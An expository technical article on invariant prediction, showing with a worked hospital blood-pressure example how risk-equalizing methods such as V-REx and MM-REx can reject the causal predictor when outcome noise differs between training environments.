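# Unequal outcome noise across training environments and penalties that equalize risk

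## What does it mean for outcome noise to differ between environments?

Invariant prediction is a branch of statistics and machine learning that develops predictors that still work when the data source changes. Its methods compare training data from several sources and are designed to keep only the relations between inputs and outcome that hold in all of them. Some methods compare the sources' average losses. V-REx (variance risk extrapolation), for instance, adds the variance of these averages to the training objective. This comparison fails when the outcome is noisier in one source than in another, because even a predictor that uses exactly the true causes has unequal losses.

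Such a source is usually called an *environment*, though some papers use "domain". Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives as examples ten different countries, or blocks of consecutive dates in an economic record. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, treat each hospital in a clinical study as an environment, and warn that a variable can look important in the hospitals studied but be useless for prediction in a new one.

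Suppose two hospitals record patients' blood pressure some months after a change of treatment, and a researcher wants to predict that reading from the rest of each patient's file. Hospital A averages several readings from a well-calibrated device, while Hospital B takes a single hurried reading by hand. Blood pressure depends on dose and age in the same way at both hospitals, but B's readings scatter more widely around the value expected from dose and age. This scatter is the *outcome noise*, the part of the outcome that its direct causes do not determine. It includes measurement error because the outcome in the data is the reading, not the true pressure.

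The file also holds the follow-up prescription, which the physician wrote after seeing the reading. This is an *effect feature*, an input that the outcome causes. In old records it sits in a column next to the dose and the age, and a learning algorithm is given no information that it came later. The prescription predicts the reading very well within these two hospitals, but the relation would break at a third hospital with different prescribing rules. The *causal predictor* ignores the prescription and gives the expected reading from the direct causes alone.

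### Avoidable error and irreducible noise

The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there. With squared error,

$$R_e(f) = E_e[(Y - f(X))^2].$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the default way to train a predictor, minimizes the average loss over all the training data without using the environment labels.

Write C for the direct causes and suppose that Y = g(C) + N, where the noise N averages to zero at every value of C and has variance σ²ₑ in environment e. For a predictor that uses only the causes, expanding the square gives

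$$R_e(f) = E_e[(g(C) - f(C))^2] + \sigma_e^2.$$

The cross term drops out because N averages to zero whatever the causes are. The remaining risk has an avoidable part, which a better f would shrink, and an irreducible part, which no function of the causes can lower. The simplest case of irreducible noise is a fair coin with outcomes 0 and 1. Always predicting one half gives a squared error of 0.25, the lowest achievable on average. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) uses this coin as its noisy environment, alongside one with no noise, to show how far a raw comparison of risks can mislead.

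The causal predictor is f = g. The avoidable part of its risk is zero, so its risk in each environment equals the noise variance there. If the noise in the readings has a standard deviation of 5 mmHg in hospital A and 10 mmHg in hospital B, the causal predictor has a risk of 25 in A and 100 in B, even though it is the same formula in both hospitals and the best function of the causes in each.

"Irreducible" is always relative to a set of inputs, though, and most of the later trouble comes from this. Let f use the effect feature as well. The cross term no longer vanishes, and the risk becomes

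$$R_e(f) = E_e[(g(C) - f(X))^2] + \sigma_e^2 - 2E_e[f(X)N].$$

The last term can pull the risk below the noise variance. The physician responded to the recorded reading, including its measurement error, so the prescription carries information about N that dose and age lack. In *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023) describe helping to predict the noise as the general way that spurious variables lower the error within a single environment. The association between these variables and the noise may weaken or reverse in other environments.

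### Two senses of heteroskedasticity

Statisticians call noise heteroskedastic when its variance is not constant. In work on environments the word has two meanings, and readers can easily mistake a theorem about one for a theorem about the other.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020), the paper that introduced V-REx, distinguishes two meanings of heteroskedasticity in a footnote. Plain "heteroskedasticity" has its ordinary statistical sense, that the predictability of Y differs across inputs. "Domain-heteroskedasticity" means that the predictability of Y at a given input differs across environments. The hospitals above are an example of domain-heteroskedasticity, or *unequal noise across environments*, because the reliability of a reading depends on the hospital where a nurse took it, even for patients with the same dose and age.

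Suppose instead that both hospitals have the same device, and it is less accurate on older patients. This is *input-dependent noise*. The variance depends on age in the same way at both hospitals, so once we know a patient's age, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the variance. The average noise can still differ if one hospital has more old patients.

The distinction matters for a theorem by Krueger and colleagues. They prove that a predictor with equal risks across a rich enough set of environments must be the causal one if the data include all the causes of Y, the environments arise from interventions on the inputs, and the noise is homoskedastic in the sense that it does not depend on the inputs. The homoskedasticity condition excludes the device that misreads older patients, but not hospital B's sloppy readings. The condition on interventions excludes those, because an intervention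 on the inputs leaves the mechanism of Y unchanged, including its noise. The theorem therefore does not cover two hospitals with constant but different noise, even though they meet the homoskedasticity condition.

### What stays the same across environments

If environments could differ in any way, data from one would not help predict outcomes in another. Every method in this area therefore assumes that some part of the relation between Y and its causes is the same in all environments. Two versions of this assumption are widely used.

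*Full-distribution invariance*, as Bühlmann states it, requires the whole distribution of Y given its causes to be the same in every environment. In the linear case, this means that all environments share one set of coefficients and one error distribution. He also gives a looser version, in which the environment must not act directly on the outcome or change the mechanism that links inputs to outcome. A worse measuring routine violates this version because it acts directly on the outcome. Wu and colleagues also adopt full-distribution invariance, and it remains a standard starting point. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), for example, assumes that the function that produces Y and the distribution of its noise are the same in every environment.

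*Mean invariance* requires only that the expected value of Y given its causes be the same everywhere:

$$E_e[Y \mid C] = g(C) \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

Fan and colleagues work with a linear version and let the noise variance vary below a ceiling. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, similarly consider an environment valid if it preserves the mean of Y given its causes and keeps the variance within a finite range. They allow the variance to change because "varying noise levels appear in real problems" and do not affect the optimal prediction rule. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, require the causal predictor's expected squared error to be the same at every value of its prediction within an environment, but let that error differ between environments.

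Unequal noise breaks full-distribution invariance but leaves mean invariance intact. For a patient of given dose and age, the expected reading is the same in both hospitals, but the spread around it is twice as wide in B. Under squared error, the best prediction in both hospitals is the expected reading, but its average error is larger in B because of the wider spread. A method that judges predictors by their errors can therefore reject a rule that is correct in every environment.

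Assuming full-distribution invariance gives a researcher more to test, since a difference in residual spread then counts as evidence against a set of inputs. But the assumption fails in ordinary cases. Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, point to biomedical studies that measure the same molecular system in different laboratories and batches. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) cites earlier work on gene perturbation in which the causal mechanisms stay the same and each environment multiplies the noise variance by its own factor.

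Some versions of invariance fall in between. Fu and Jiang observe that most existing approaches state invariance through the conditional mean, and propose holding a chosen quantile of Y fixed instead. Whether this invariance holds under unequal noise depends on the quantile. If the noise in the two hospitals is normal, the median reading given dose and age is the same in both, but the 90th percentile is about 6.4 mmHg above the expected reading in A and 12.8 mmHg above it in B.

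Noise on the inputs also leads to unequal losses, but it is a different problem because it can change the correct rule, whereas noise only on the outcome leaves that rule the same in every environment. In *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) consider photographs of dogs in which snow covers the coat in one environment and water wets it in the other. They note that even an optimal invariant model then has different losses in different environments, which is also true of the hospitals. But if hospital B recorded the dose inaccurately, the best prediction in B would respond less steeply to the recorded dose than in A, because part of the variation in B's records would be error. Mean invariance would then fail for the recorded dose.

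### A two-environment example

A model with three variables is enough to see the problem in numbers. It adapts an example of Arjovsky and colleagues:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2.$$

X1 is the cause (the dose), Y is the outcome (the reading), and X2 is the effect feature (the follow-up prescription). The noise terms are independent with mean zero and variance 1, except that the outcome noise NY has variance 4 in environment B. In the original example, the variance of X1 changes with that of the outcome noise. Here X1 has variance 1 in both environments, so only the variance of the outcome noise differs between A and B.

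Consider linear predictors αX1 + βX2. The causal predictor has α = 1 and β = 0. To find the risk of any other choice, substitute the equations of the model into the prediction error:

$$Y - \alpha X_1 - \beta X_2 = (1-\alpha-\beta)N_1 + (1-\beta)N_Y - \beta N_2.$$

The three terms are independent, so their variances add up. With s for the variance of the outcome noise,

$$R = (1-\alpha-\beta)^2 + (1-\beta)^2 s + \beta^2.$$

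ERM with equal amounts of data from A and B minimizes the average of the two risks. Since s enters the formula linearly, averaging the risks is the same as setting s to its average, 2.5. The weight α appears only in the first square, and α = 1 − β makes that square zero. This leaves 2.5(1 − β)² + β² to minimize. The derivative is zero when 5(1 − β) = 2β, so

$$\beta = \tfrac{5}{7}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{2}{7}.$$

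Ordinary training, with no invariance penalty, already puts two and a half times as much weight on the effect as on the cause. The same steps for a single environment give β = s/(s + 1), which matches the formula in Arjovsky and colleagues. So the noisier the outcome, the more ERM relies on the effect feature. With their variances of 10 and 20, ERM on an equal mix of the two environments would put 15/16 of the weight on X2.

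The table compares four predictors. Environment C is a new hospital where the prescription is unrelated to the reading (X2 = N2) and the outcome noise has variance 1.

| Predictor | α | β | Risk in A | Risk in B | Average of A and B | Risk in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| ERM on A and B | 2/7 | 5/7 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 2.02 |
| Best in A alone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
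| Best in B alone | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 2.28 |

The causal predictor is the worst of the four in both training environments. Its risks of 1 and 4 equal the noise variances, while a predictor that also uses X2 can reach 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B. If every future hospital resembled A and B, there would be no reason to use the causal predictor. The reason to use it is that X2 may change. In C, the ERM solution has twice the risk of the causal predictor. If the relation reverses, so that X2 = −Y + N2 with the outcome noise still at variance 1, the ERM solution has a risk of about 5.5 and the causal predictor stays at 1. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out for their version, no predictor that puts weight on X2 has a bounded risk over all possible changes to X2, because X2 can be arbitrarily large.

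A simulation by Yang and colleagues has the same structure, with a cause, an outcome, an effect of the outcome and a single training distribution. Its outcome noise has variance 4.01. ERM's test error was 2.86 when the effect's mechanism was the same as in training, and between 8.93 and 13.86 after three changes to that mechanism. The causal predictor's error stayed at about 4.01 throughout.

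## Why does penalizing the variance of risks reject the causal predictor?

ERM does poorly in hospital C because it puts most of its weight on the effect feature. V-REx is meant to remove that weight by using the environment labels. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues define its objective for m training environments as

$$J(f) = \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f) + \gamma \,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big).$$

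The variance is taken over environments, not patients. It is the average squared distance of the m risks from their mean, which for two environments is ((R_A − R_B)/2)². The penalty weight γ is zero or positive. The paper calls it β, but here β is the weight on X2. With γ = 0 and equal amounts of data from each environment, the objective is that of ERM. As γ grows, the objective grows without limit for every predictor with unequal risks. If some predictor has equal risks, the differences between the V-REx solution's risks therefore shrink to zero.

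Colored MNIST, an image task that Arjovsky and colleagues built, illustrates the motive for penalizing variance. The task is to classify a handwritten digit, colored red or green, as 0–4 or 5–9. Color gives the right group for 80% of the digits in one training environment and 90% in the other. Shape gives the right group for 75% in both. If the risk is the error rate, a predictor that uses only color has risks of 0.20 and 0.10, and one that uses only shape has a risk of 0.25 in both environments. ERM therefore favors color. But the color predictor's risks have a variance of 0.0025 and the shape predictor's have zero variance, so the shape predictor has the lower objective once γ exceeds 80.

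Why should unequal risks count against color? A risk is an average over a distribution, so it changes linearly when the distribution moves along a straight line. Start at the first environment and move t times the distance to the second. The risk becomes

$$R_1 + t\,(R_2 - R_1).$$

Values of t between 0 and 1 represent mixtures of the training data, and values outside that range continue the observed change, which is the "extrapolation" in the method's name. In the test environment of Colored MNIST, color gives the right group only 10% of the time. This corresponds to t = −7, where the color predictor's risk is 0.20 + 7 × 0.10 = 0.90. The shape predictor's risk stays at 0.25 for every t because its two training risks are equal.

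The argument works here because shape, the stable feature, is equally reliable in both training environments. A predictor based only on shape therefore has the same risk in both, and any difference in risk comes from the unstable feature.

### How equal risks can identify the causes

Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems about the predictor that has the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal in all environments. V-REx approaches this predictor as γ grows. Both theorems assume that the inputs include all the causes of Y, that environments differ only by interventions on the inputs, and that the noise is homoskedastic across input values.

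Theorem 1 is about linear models with squared error, where every variable is a linear function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. For each input, an experimenter sets that input to a different constant in each of three environments, overriding whatever normally determines it. Under these conditions, the predictor must have exactly the causal coefficients. The number of environments required grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

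The proof is short, and the hospital model is enough to follow it. Suppose hospitals fix the follow-up prescription X2 at a constant x for every patient. The prediction error is then (1 − α)N1 + NY − βx, and with outcome noise of variance s the risk is

$$R = (1-\alpha)^2 + s + \beta^2 x^2.$$

If β is not zero, this is a quadratic in x, and a quadratic takes any given value at no more than two points. Three different constants therefore can't all give the same risk, so β must be zero. If hospitals instead fix the dose X1 at x, the risk with β = 0 is (1 − α)²x² + s, and α must be 1 by the same argument.

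When a predictor with more inputs has wrong coefficients, at least one of the inputs with a wrong coefficient is not a direct or indirect cause of the others. Setting that input to x leaves the others unchanged, so the risk is again a quadratic in x whose leading coefficient is the squared error in that input's coefficient. If the risk is equal at three different values of x, this error must be zero.

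Krueger and colleagues adapted the proof of Theorem 1 from the 2016 paper by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen that introduced invariant causal prediction. The original proof requires the whole distribution of the prediction errors to match between environments, but Theorem 1 requires only their mean square to match.

Theorem 2 drops linearity and lets the predictor be any function that outputs a probability distribution for Y, but it requires equal risks under every intervention on the inputs. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest only when the predicted distribution is the true one. If another predictor g differs from the causal mechanism at some input value x, g has a higher risk in the environment where an intervention sets all inputs to x. The experimenter chose the effect features there, so they carry no information about Y, and the causal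 mechanism gives the true distribution. Each predictor's risk is the same in every environment, so g is worse in all of them.

Krueger and colleagues offer Theorem 2 only as insight into the principle, since nobody has data from infinitely many interventions. The theorem still shows that the argument needs the causal mechanism to have equal risks across environments, because otherwise the mechanism is not among the candidates.

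### Where the proofs need equal noise

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on s being the same at all three constants, so that it drops out of the comparison. Suppose instead that three hospitals fix the prescription at 0, 1 and √3, and their outcome noise has variances of 4, 3 and 1. The causal predictor then has risks of 4, 3 and 1, while the predictor with α = 1 and β = 1 has risks of 4 + 0, 3 + 1 and 1 + 3, which all equal 4.

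The prescription is constant within each of these hospitals and carries no information about any patient's reading. Including it only adds error, and adds the most where the noise is smallest. This predictor's risks are equal across the hospitals, so its variance penalty is zero, and no other linear predictor with equal risks has a lower risk. A large γ therefore selects it over the causal predictor, even though the causal predictor's risk is no higher in any of the three hospitals.

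A later recovery theorem makes the role of the noise explicit. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat environments as random draws and choose the predictor that minimizes a high quantile of its risk across them. If the risks are roughly normal, the q-quantile is

$$\text{mean of the risks} + z_q \times \text{standard deviation of the risks},$$

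where z_q is the q-quantile of the standard normal distribution. This is close to V-REx, with a penalty on the standard deviation instead of the variance. As q approaches 1, z_q grows without limit and forces the risks together, provided that some predictor has equal risks. It grows slowly, so their experiments on Colored MNIST used values of q between 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Their theorem then gives conditions under which the lowest-risk predictor with equal risks is the causal one. Let Y = b·X + N, let the predictor have coefficients b̂, and write d = b − b̂ for the error in the coefficients. The risk is

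$$R_e = E_e[(d \cdot X)^2] + 2E_e[N\,(d \cdot X)] + E_e[N^2].$$

The last term is the causal predictor's risk. The first two terms sum to the excess risk, which is how much higher another predictor's risk is than the causal predictor's. This sum can be negative because effect features help to predict N. Eastwood and colleagues assume that the causal predictor's risk is the same in every environment. The last term is then constant, so equal risks imply equal excess risks. The causal predictor's excess risk is zero everywhere, so an equal-risk predictor that matches or beats it must have the same excess risk, zero or below, in every environment. Their remaining assumption is that only d = 0 achieves this.

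This step fails in the two-environment example. The predictor that uses only the effect (α = 0, β = 1) has unequal excess risks, 0 in A and −3 in B. The causal predictor's risks are 1 in A and 4 in B, so the effect-only predictor's total risk is 1 + 0 = 1 in A and 4 − 3 = 1 in B.

Later work makes weaker assumptions about the interventions than these theorems do. Eastwood and colleagues need each input to be set to only one constant, where Theorem 1 needs three, and they also allow interventions that shift an input or change its noise. If the other inputs vary enough, only the effects of Y need an intervention. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, also match risks and show that two environments can be enough, however many inputs there are. In their setting, perturbations added to the inputs differ across environments,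 while the causal model of the outcome stays the same. None of these results solves the problem of unequal outcome noise. Eastwood and colleagues say that any method that infers causes from equal risks needs the causal predictor to have the same risk in every environment. That seems right, since such a method discards the causal predictor whenever its risks differ.

### What equal risks require in the scalar model

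The two-environment example allows an exact answer to what V-REx selects instead. Keep all its coefficients at 1, but let each noise term have its own variance. The risk of the predictor αX1 + βX2 is

$$R = (\alpha+\beta-1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N_1) + (\beta-1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N_Y) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N_2).$$

Each variance is multiplied by a squared factor that depends only on the predictor. If only one of the three variances changes between environments, the risks are equal only if its factor is zero.

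Suppose that only Var(N2) changes, so that physicians at one hospital prescribe less predictably. Equal risks require β = 0, and the risk is then lowest at α = 1. These are the causal predictor's coefficients, so V-REx works as intended.

If only Var(NY) changes, the risks are equal only when β = 1. The risk is then α²Var(N1) + Var(N2), which is lowest at α = 0. The result is the *effect-only predictor*, which does not use the dose and takes the follow-up prescription as its estimate of the reading. Krueger and colleagues derive both cases and report that their method does poorly in simulations where the outcome noise varies.

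When only Var(N1) changes, because one hospital uses a wider range of doses, equal risks require just α + β = 1. The ERM solution already satisfies this. The lowest risk on that line is at

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(N_Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(N_Y) + \mathrm{Var}(N_2)},$$

which is also the ERM solution, so the penalty is zero there and changes nothing. Eastwood and colleagues give a different answer for this case, the causal predictor when the outcome noise is smaller than the noise in the effect and the effect-only predictor when it is larger. That looks like a slip. With both variances at 1, the causal and effect-only predictors each have a risk of 1, and equal weights on the two inputs give 0.5. Equal outcome noise is therefore not sufficient for V-REx to find the causes. The environments also have to differ in how the effect feature arises.

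If Var(N1) and Var(NY) both rise, as in the original example of Arjovsky and colleagues, equal risks require β = 1 and α = 0. In that example, both noise variances are 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the causal predictor has risks of 10 and 20, while the effect-only predictor has a risk of 1 in both environments.

However, the effect-only predictor need not be a good one. If the prescription responds only weakly to the reading, so that X2 = 0.1Y + N2, and the outcome noise again has variance 1 in A and 4 in B, then cancelling NY requires a weight of 10 on X2, which also multiplies N2 by 10. The resulting risk is 100 in both hospitals. The causal predictor has risks of 1 in A and 4 in B, and a predictor that always outputs the average reading has risks of 2 and 5. Even so, V-REx approaches the predictor with a risk of 100 as γ grows, because every other linear predictor with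 equal risks has a higher risk. Krueger and colleagues warn more generally that their method can force equally bad predictions everywhere because it does not distinguish inherent noise from a poor fit.

### From ERM to the effect-only predictor

In the two-environment example with all coefficients equal to 1, the causal predictor's risks of 1 and 4 have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 2.25. The effect-only predictor's risks of 1 and 1 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0. The V-REx objective, which is the sum of the risks plus γ times their variance, is 5 + 2.25γ for the causal predictor and 2 for the effect-only predictor. The causal predictor is worse on both terms, so no penalty weight makes it the better of the two. In Colored MNIST, however, the shape predictor had the higher average risk but the lower variance, so a large enough penalty could make up for the difference in average risk.

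The minimum of the objective can be traced exactly. The difference between the two risks is

$$R_B - R_A = 3(1-\beta)^2,$$

which does not depend on α. The best α is therefore 1 − β at every penalty weight, as it was for ERM. Write u = 1 − β, which is then also the weight on the cause. The objective becomes

$$J = \tfrac{9}{4}\gamma u^4 + 5u^2 + 2(1-u)^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

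$$9\gamma u^3 + 14u = 4.$$

At γ = 0 this gives u = 2/7, the ERM solution. The left side increases with both u and γ, so u falls as γ rises. Every increase in γ, however small, therefore moves weight from the cause to the effect. As before, the prescription is unrelated to the reading in Hospital C, shown in the last column.

| Penalty weight γ | Weight on cause (α) | Weight on effect (β) | Risk in A | Risk in B | Risk in C |
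|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 2.22 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 2.50 |
| 1000 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 2.73 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Causal predictor, for comparison | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Every increase in γ makes the predictor worse in C, where the causal predictor has a risk of 1. If the prescription reverses its relation to the reading, so that X2 = −Y + N2, the risk rises from about 5.5 for the ERM solution to 9 for the effect-only predictor. A researcher who sees only the training risks would find nothing wrong, because the risks move closer together as γ grows, just as they would if the method were working.

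Quantile risk minimization also rejects the causal predictor. With the normal approximation and the same two hospitals, minimizing the median risk (z = 0) gives the ERM solution, and minimizing the 99% quantile already puts a weight of about 0.88 on the effect.

No penalty based only on the training risks can avoid this in general. In a second pair of hospitals, the outcome noise has variance 1 in both, while N2 has variance 1 in A and 4 in B. The risk formula for this pair is the old one with β and 1 − β exchanged, so any pair of risks that a linear predictor reaches in the first problem is also reached by one in the second. The predictor with risks of 1 and 1 is effect-only in the first problem and causal in the second, and the reverse is true of the predictor with risks of 1 and 4. A method that ranks linear predictors only by their training risks therefore ranks these pairs of risks the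 same way in both problems, so if it finds the causes in one, it must miss them in the other. It needs further information, such as the noise level in each hospital or how the errors relate to the inputs.

### Is the effect-only predictor the wrong answer?

Eastwood and colleagues accept that equal risks are the wrong criterion here for finding the causes of Y, but they argue that the effect-only predictor has an advantage if the aim is stable performance. Its risk stays at Var(N2) however noisy the outcome becomes, while the causal predictor's risk grows with the noise without limit.

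The rejection of the causal predictor follows from the extrapolation argument. V-REx protects against larger versions of the differences between training environments, and hospitals A and B differ only in outcome noise. Moving t times the distance from A to B gives a noise variance of 1 + 3t. The causal predictor's risk is also 1 + 3t, while the effect-only predictor's risk is 1 for every t.

The protection is of limited use, though. At a noise variance of s, the ERM solution has a risk of (4s + 25)/49, which is below 1 until s exceeds 6, so the penalty makes predictions worse at every noise level between those of A and B and for some way beyond. The guarantee also holds only while physicians prescribe as they did in the training hospitals, and a researcher who could count on that would have little need for an invariance method.

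Krueger and colleagues reply differently. Their method assumes that the mechanism of Y is the same in all environments, which rules out interventions on Y, and they do not consider this overly restrictive. They leave to future work a version that relies on the weaker assumption of mean invariance. Assuming an identical mechanism may be reasonable where one procedure produces every outcome label, but it is harder to defend when each hospital measures the outcome with its own device.

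### When no predictor has equal risks

So far some linear predictor has always had equal risks. Let all three noise variances now be larger in B than in A, by amounts D1, DY and D2. The difference between the risks is

$$R_B - R_A = (\alpha+\beta-1)^2 D_1 + (\beta-1)^2 D_Y + \beta^2 D_2.$$

All three terms are zero or positive, so the difference is zero only if all three are zero. The second term is zero only when β = 1, and the third only when β = 0. No linear predictor meets both conditions, and adding an intercept doesn't help because it raises both risks by the same amount.

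This conflict does not depend on the first term, so a rise in Var(NY) and Var(N2) is enough to cause it. Eastwood and colleagues state more generally that no solution exists when these two variances change. With two environments, that is true only if both variances rise or both fall. Suppose Var(NY) goes from 1 to 4 while Var(N2) goes from 4 to 1. The predictor with α = β = 1/2 then has a risk of 1.25 in both hospitals. It is also the ERM solution, so V-REx does not change it.

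When all three variances rise, the objective goes to infinity with γ for every linear predictor, but its minimum still settles at the point where the risks are closest together:

$$\beta = \frac{D_Y}{D_Y + D_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{D_2}{D_Y + D_2}.$$

Under a large penalty, the weights depend on how much the variance of each noise rises between environments. If the variance rises by 3 for the outcome noise and by 1 for the noise in the effect, the predictor puts 3/4 of the weight on the effect. If the rises are 1 and 3 instead, it puts 1/4 there. As the penalty grows, the predictor approaches the causal one only if DY, the rise in the variance of the outcome noise, is zero.

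Such a difference in risks may have little to do with causes, as a change of units shows. Suppose hospitals A and B are identical, with all noise variances at 1, except that B records dose, reading and prescription in units half the size. All of B's numbers double, and its noise variances rise from 1 to 4. Every linear predictor without an intercept then has four times the risk in B as in A. Lowering the risk in A therefore also lowers the variance of the risks, so the V-REx objective has its minimum at the ERM solution, α = β = 1/2, whatever the value of γ. The risks there are 0.5 and 2, with a variance of about 0.56. The causal predictor has risks of 1 and 4, and their variance is 2.25, the same as in the original example.

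## Does minimax risk extrapolation fail in the same way?

V-REx is the simpler of two methods that Krueger and colleagues derive from the same idea. The other, minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), also moves weight from the cause to the effect when hospitals A and B differ in outcome noise. But its objective equals the risk in an imagined third hospital, so we can say exactly which future hospitals its predictor suits.

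### The bound on the weights

MM-REx takes a weighted sum of the environments' risks, using for each predictor the weights that make the sum largest, and minimizes the result. For m training environments the objective is

$$M(f) = \max_{w} \sum_{e=1}^{m} w_e R_e(f), \qquad \sum_e w_e = 1, \quad w_e \ge \lambda.$$

The bound λ may be negative. For any given predictor, the sum is largest when every environment except the worst has the minimum weight λ and the worst has all the rest. This gives the closed form

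$$M(f) = (1 - m\lambda)\max_e R_e(f) + \lambda \sum_e R_e(f).$$

At λ = 1/m the weights must all be equal, and the method is ERM with equal amounts of data from each environment. At λ = 0 the objective is the highest training risk, and minimizing it is called *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO). When λ is negative, the worst environment has a weight above 1 and the others have negative weights, so the objective falls if the predictor gets worse in an easy environment. As λ goes to −∞, the objective grows without limit for every predictor with unequal risks.

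With two environments, 2M(f) is the sum of the risks plus (1 − 2λ) times the absolute difference between them. V-REx penalizes the square of the same difference.

Group DRO protects against any mixture of the training environments, because the risk in a mixture is an average of the training risks and can't exceed the largest of them. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) restates this known result and extends it to regret. Colored MNIST shows why protection against mixtures may not be enough. Group DRO selects color over shape, because color's worst training error rate is 0.20 and shape's is 0.25. The MM-REx objective is 0.20 − 0.10λ for color and 0.25 for shape, so MM-REx selects shape when λ is below −0.5. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, group DRO classified 22.3% of the test digits correctly and MM-REx 66.1%, where 75% is the best possible.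 Some results in that comparison came from tuning on the test set, but the gap is large.

*Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) compares the sets of weighted risks that group DRO and MM-REx cover. By its measure, MM-REx's set is larger by a factor of (1 − mλ)², which is 9 for two environments at λ = −1. The paper concludes that MM-REx is more robust than group DRO. The larger set is only useful if future environments lie in the directions where it has grown, and with unequal outcome noise they may not.

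### What MM-REx selects in the two hospitals

Hospital B's risk is at least as high as A's for every linear predictor, so B has weight 1 − λ and A has weight λ. The risk is linear in the variance of the outcome noise, which is 1 in A and 4 in B. The weighted sum is therefore the risk in a single hospital whose outcome noise has variance

$$4(1-\lambda) + \lambda = 4 - 3\lambda.$$

The best weight on the effect feature at a noise variance of s is s/(s + 1), so MM-REx selects

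$$\beta = \frac{4-3\lambda}{5-3\lambda}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{5-3\lambda}.$$

Group DRO gives β = 0.8, the same predictor as least squares on B alone, so the data from A have no influence. Freni and colleagues warn that, under squared error, the environment with the largest noise variance can dominate the objective. MM-REx gives the effect a weight of 0.875 at λ = −1 and about 0.97 at λ = −10, and in the limit it gives the effect-only predictor.

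V-REx follows the path from ERM to the effect-only predictor as its penalty grows. MM-REx with λ = −1 gives exactly the same predictor as V-REx with γ = 128. So MM-REx fails in the same way if the aim is to recover the cause.

### Does the imagined hospital exist?

A weighted sum of risks is also the risk under a weighted sum of the data distributions, but with negative weights that sum may not be a probability distribution. In Colored MNIST, λ = −7 reproduces the real test environment, but at λ = −9 color would have to predict the label correctly −10% of the time. In the hospital example, if the noise is normal, the density at zero outcome noise is twice as high in A as in B. At λ = −1, the weights are −1 on A and 2 on B, so the combined density at that point is zero, and below λ = −1 it is negative. Krueger and colleagues call these sums quasi-distributions and leave open how negative probabilities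 affect the solutions.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski doubt that this reweighting captures what people mean by extrapolation in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (2021). However negative λ is, the maximum always falls on one of m fixed combinations of the training risks, so a single round is the same kind of problem as minimizing the worst of m risks. They then study a repeated game in which new weights arrive every round, and prove that doing well is NP-hard once the weights can be negative. They do not say what a better model of extrapolation would be.

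The negative densities cause no problem for linear predictors in the two hospitals. Squared error depends only on the variances here, so an ordinary hospital with an outcome noise variance of 4 − 3λ gives every linear predictor the same risk as the quasi-distribution.

The result is different for a flexible predictor. Patients with X2 = X1, whose prescription is what the dose would lead one to expect, are about 1.6 times as common in A as in B. Below λ ≈ −1.7 their total weight is negative, and as long as B has the higher risk, worse predictions for these patients lower the objective. It is hard to see what future hospital would justify that.

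The linear case has a general theorem behind it. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, study linear models in which any noise term, including that of the outcome, can change between environments. For two environments, their method minimizes

$$R_A + k\,(R_B - R_A),$$

which is the MM-REx objective here with k = 1 − λ. (With more environments the methods differ, because MM-REx can give every environment but the worst a negative weight, while theirs can do so only for the quietest.) They prove that the solution has the lowest worst-case risk over all environments whose noise stays within a bound, namely A's noise plus k times the increase from A to B. If the noise terms are independent, the bound in the example allows an outcome noise variance of up to 4 − 3λ, and variances of up to 1 for the noise in the dose and the prescription.

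So when MM-REx favors the effect feature, it gives the best linear predictor for hospitals that differ from A in the same way as B, but by a larger amount. Shen and colleagues illustrate the advantage in an example with one input, hidden common causes, and shifts in both the input and the outcome. The causal coefficient's error grew with the size of the shift, and their method clearly outperformed all the alternatives, including group DRO. The test shifts were scaled copies of the training shift, which is the case the theorem was designed for.

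The theorem also requires one environment to have no more noise than any other in every noise term and every combination of those terms. Hospital A meets this condition.

### Two future hospitals

Suppose we use the predictor at one of two new hospitals. Hospital D has a very poor device, so Var(NY) = 100, but its physicians prescribe the way physicians in A and B do. Hospital E measures as well as A does, with Var(NY) = 1, but its physicians respond to the readings much less consistently, so Var(N2) = 25.

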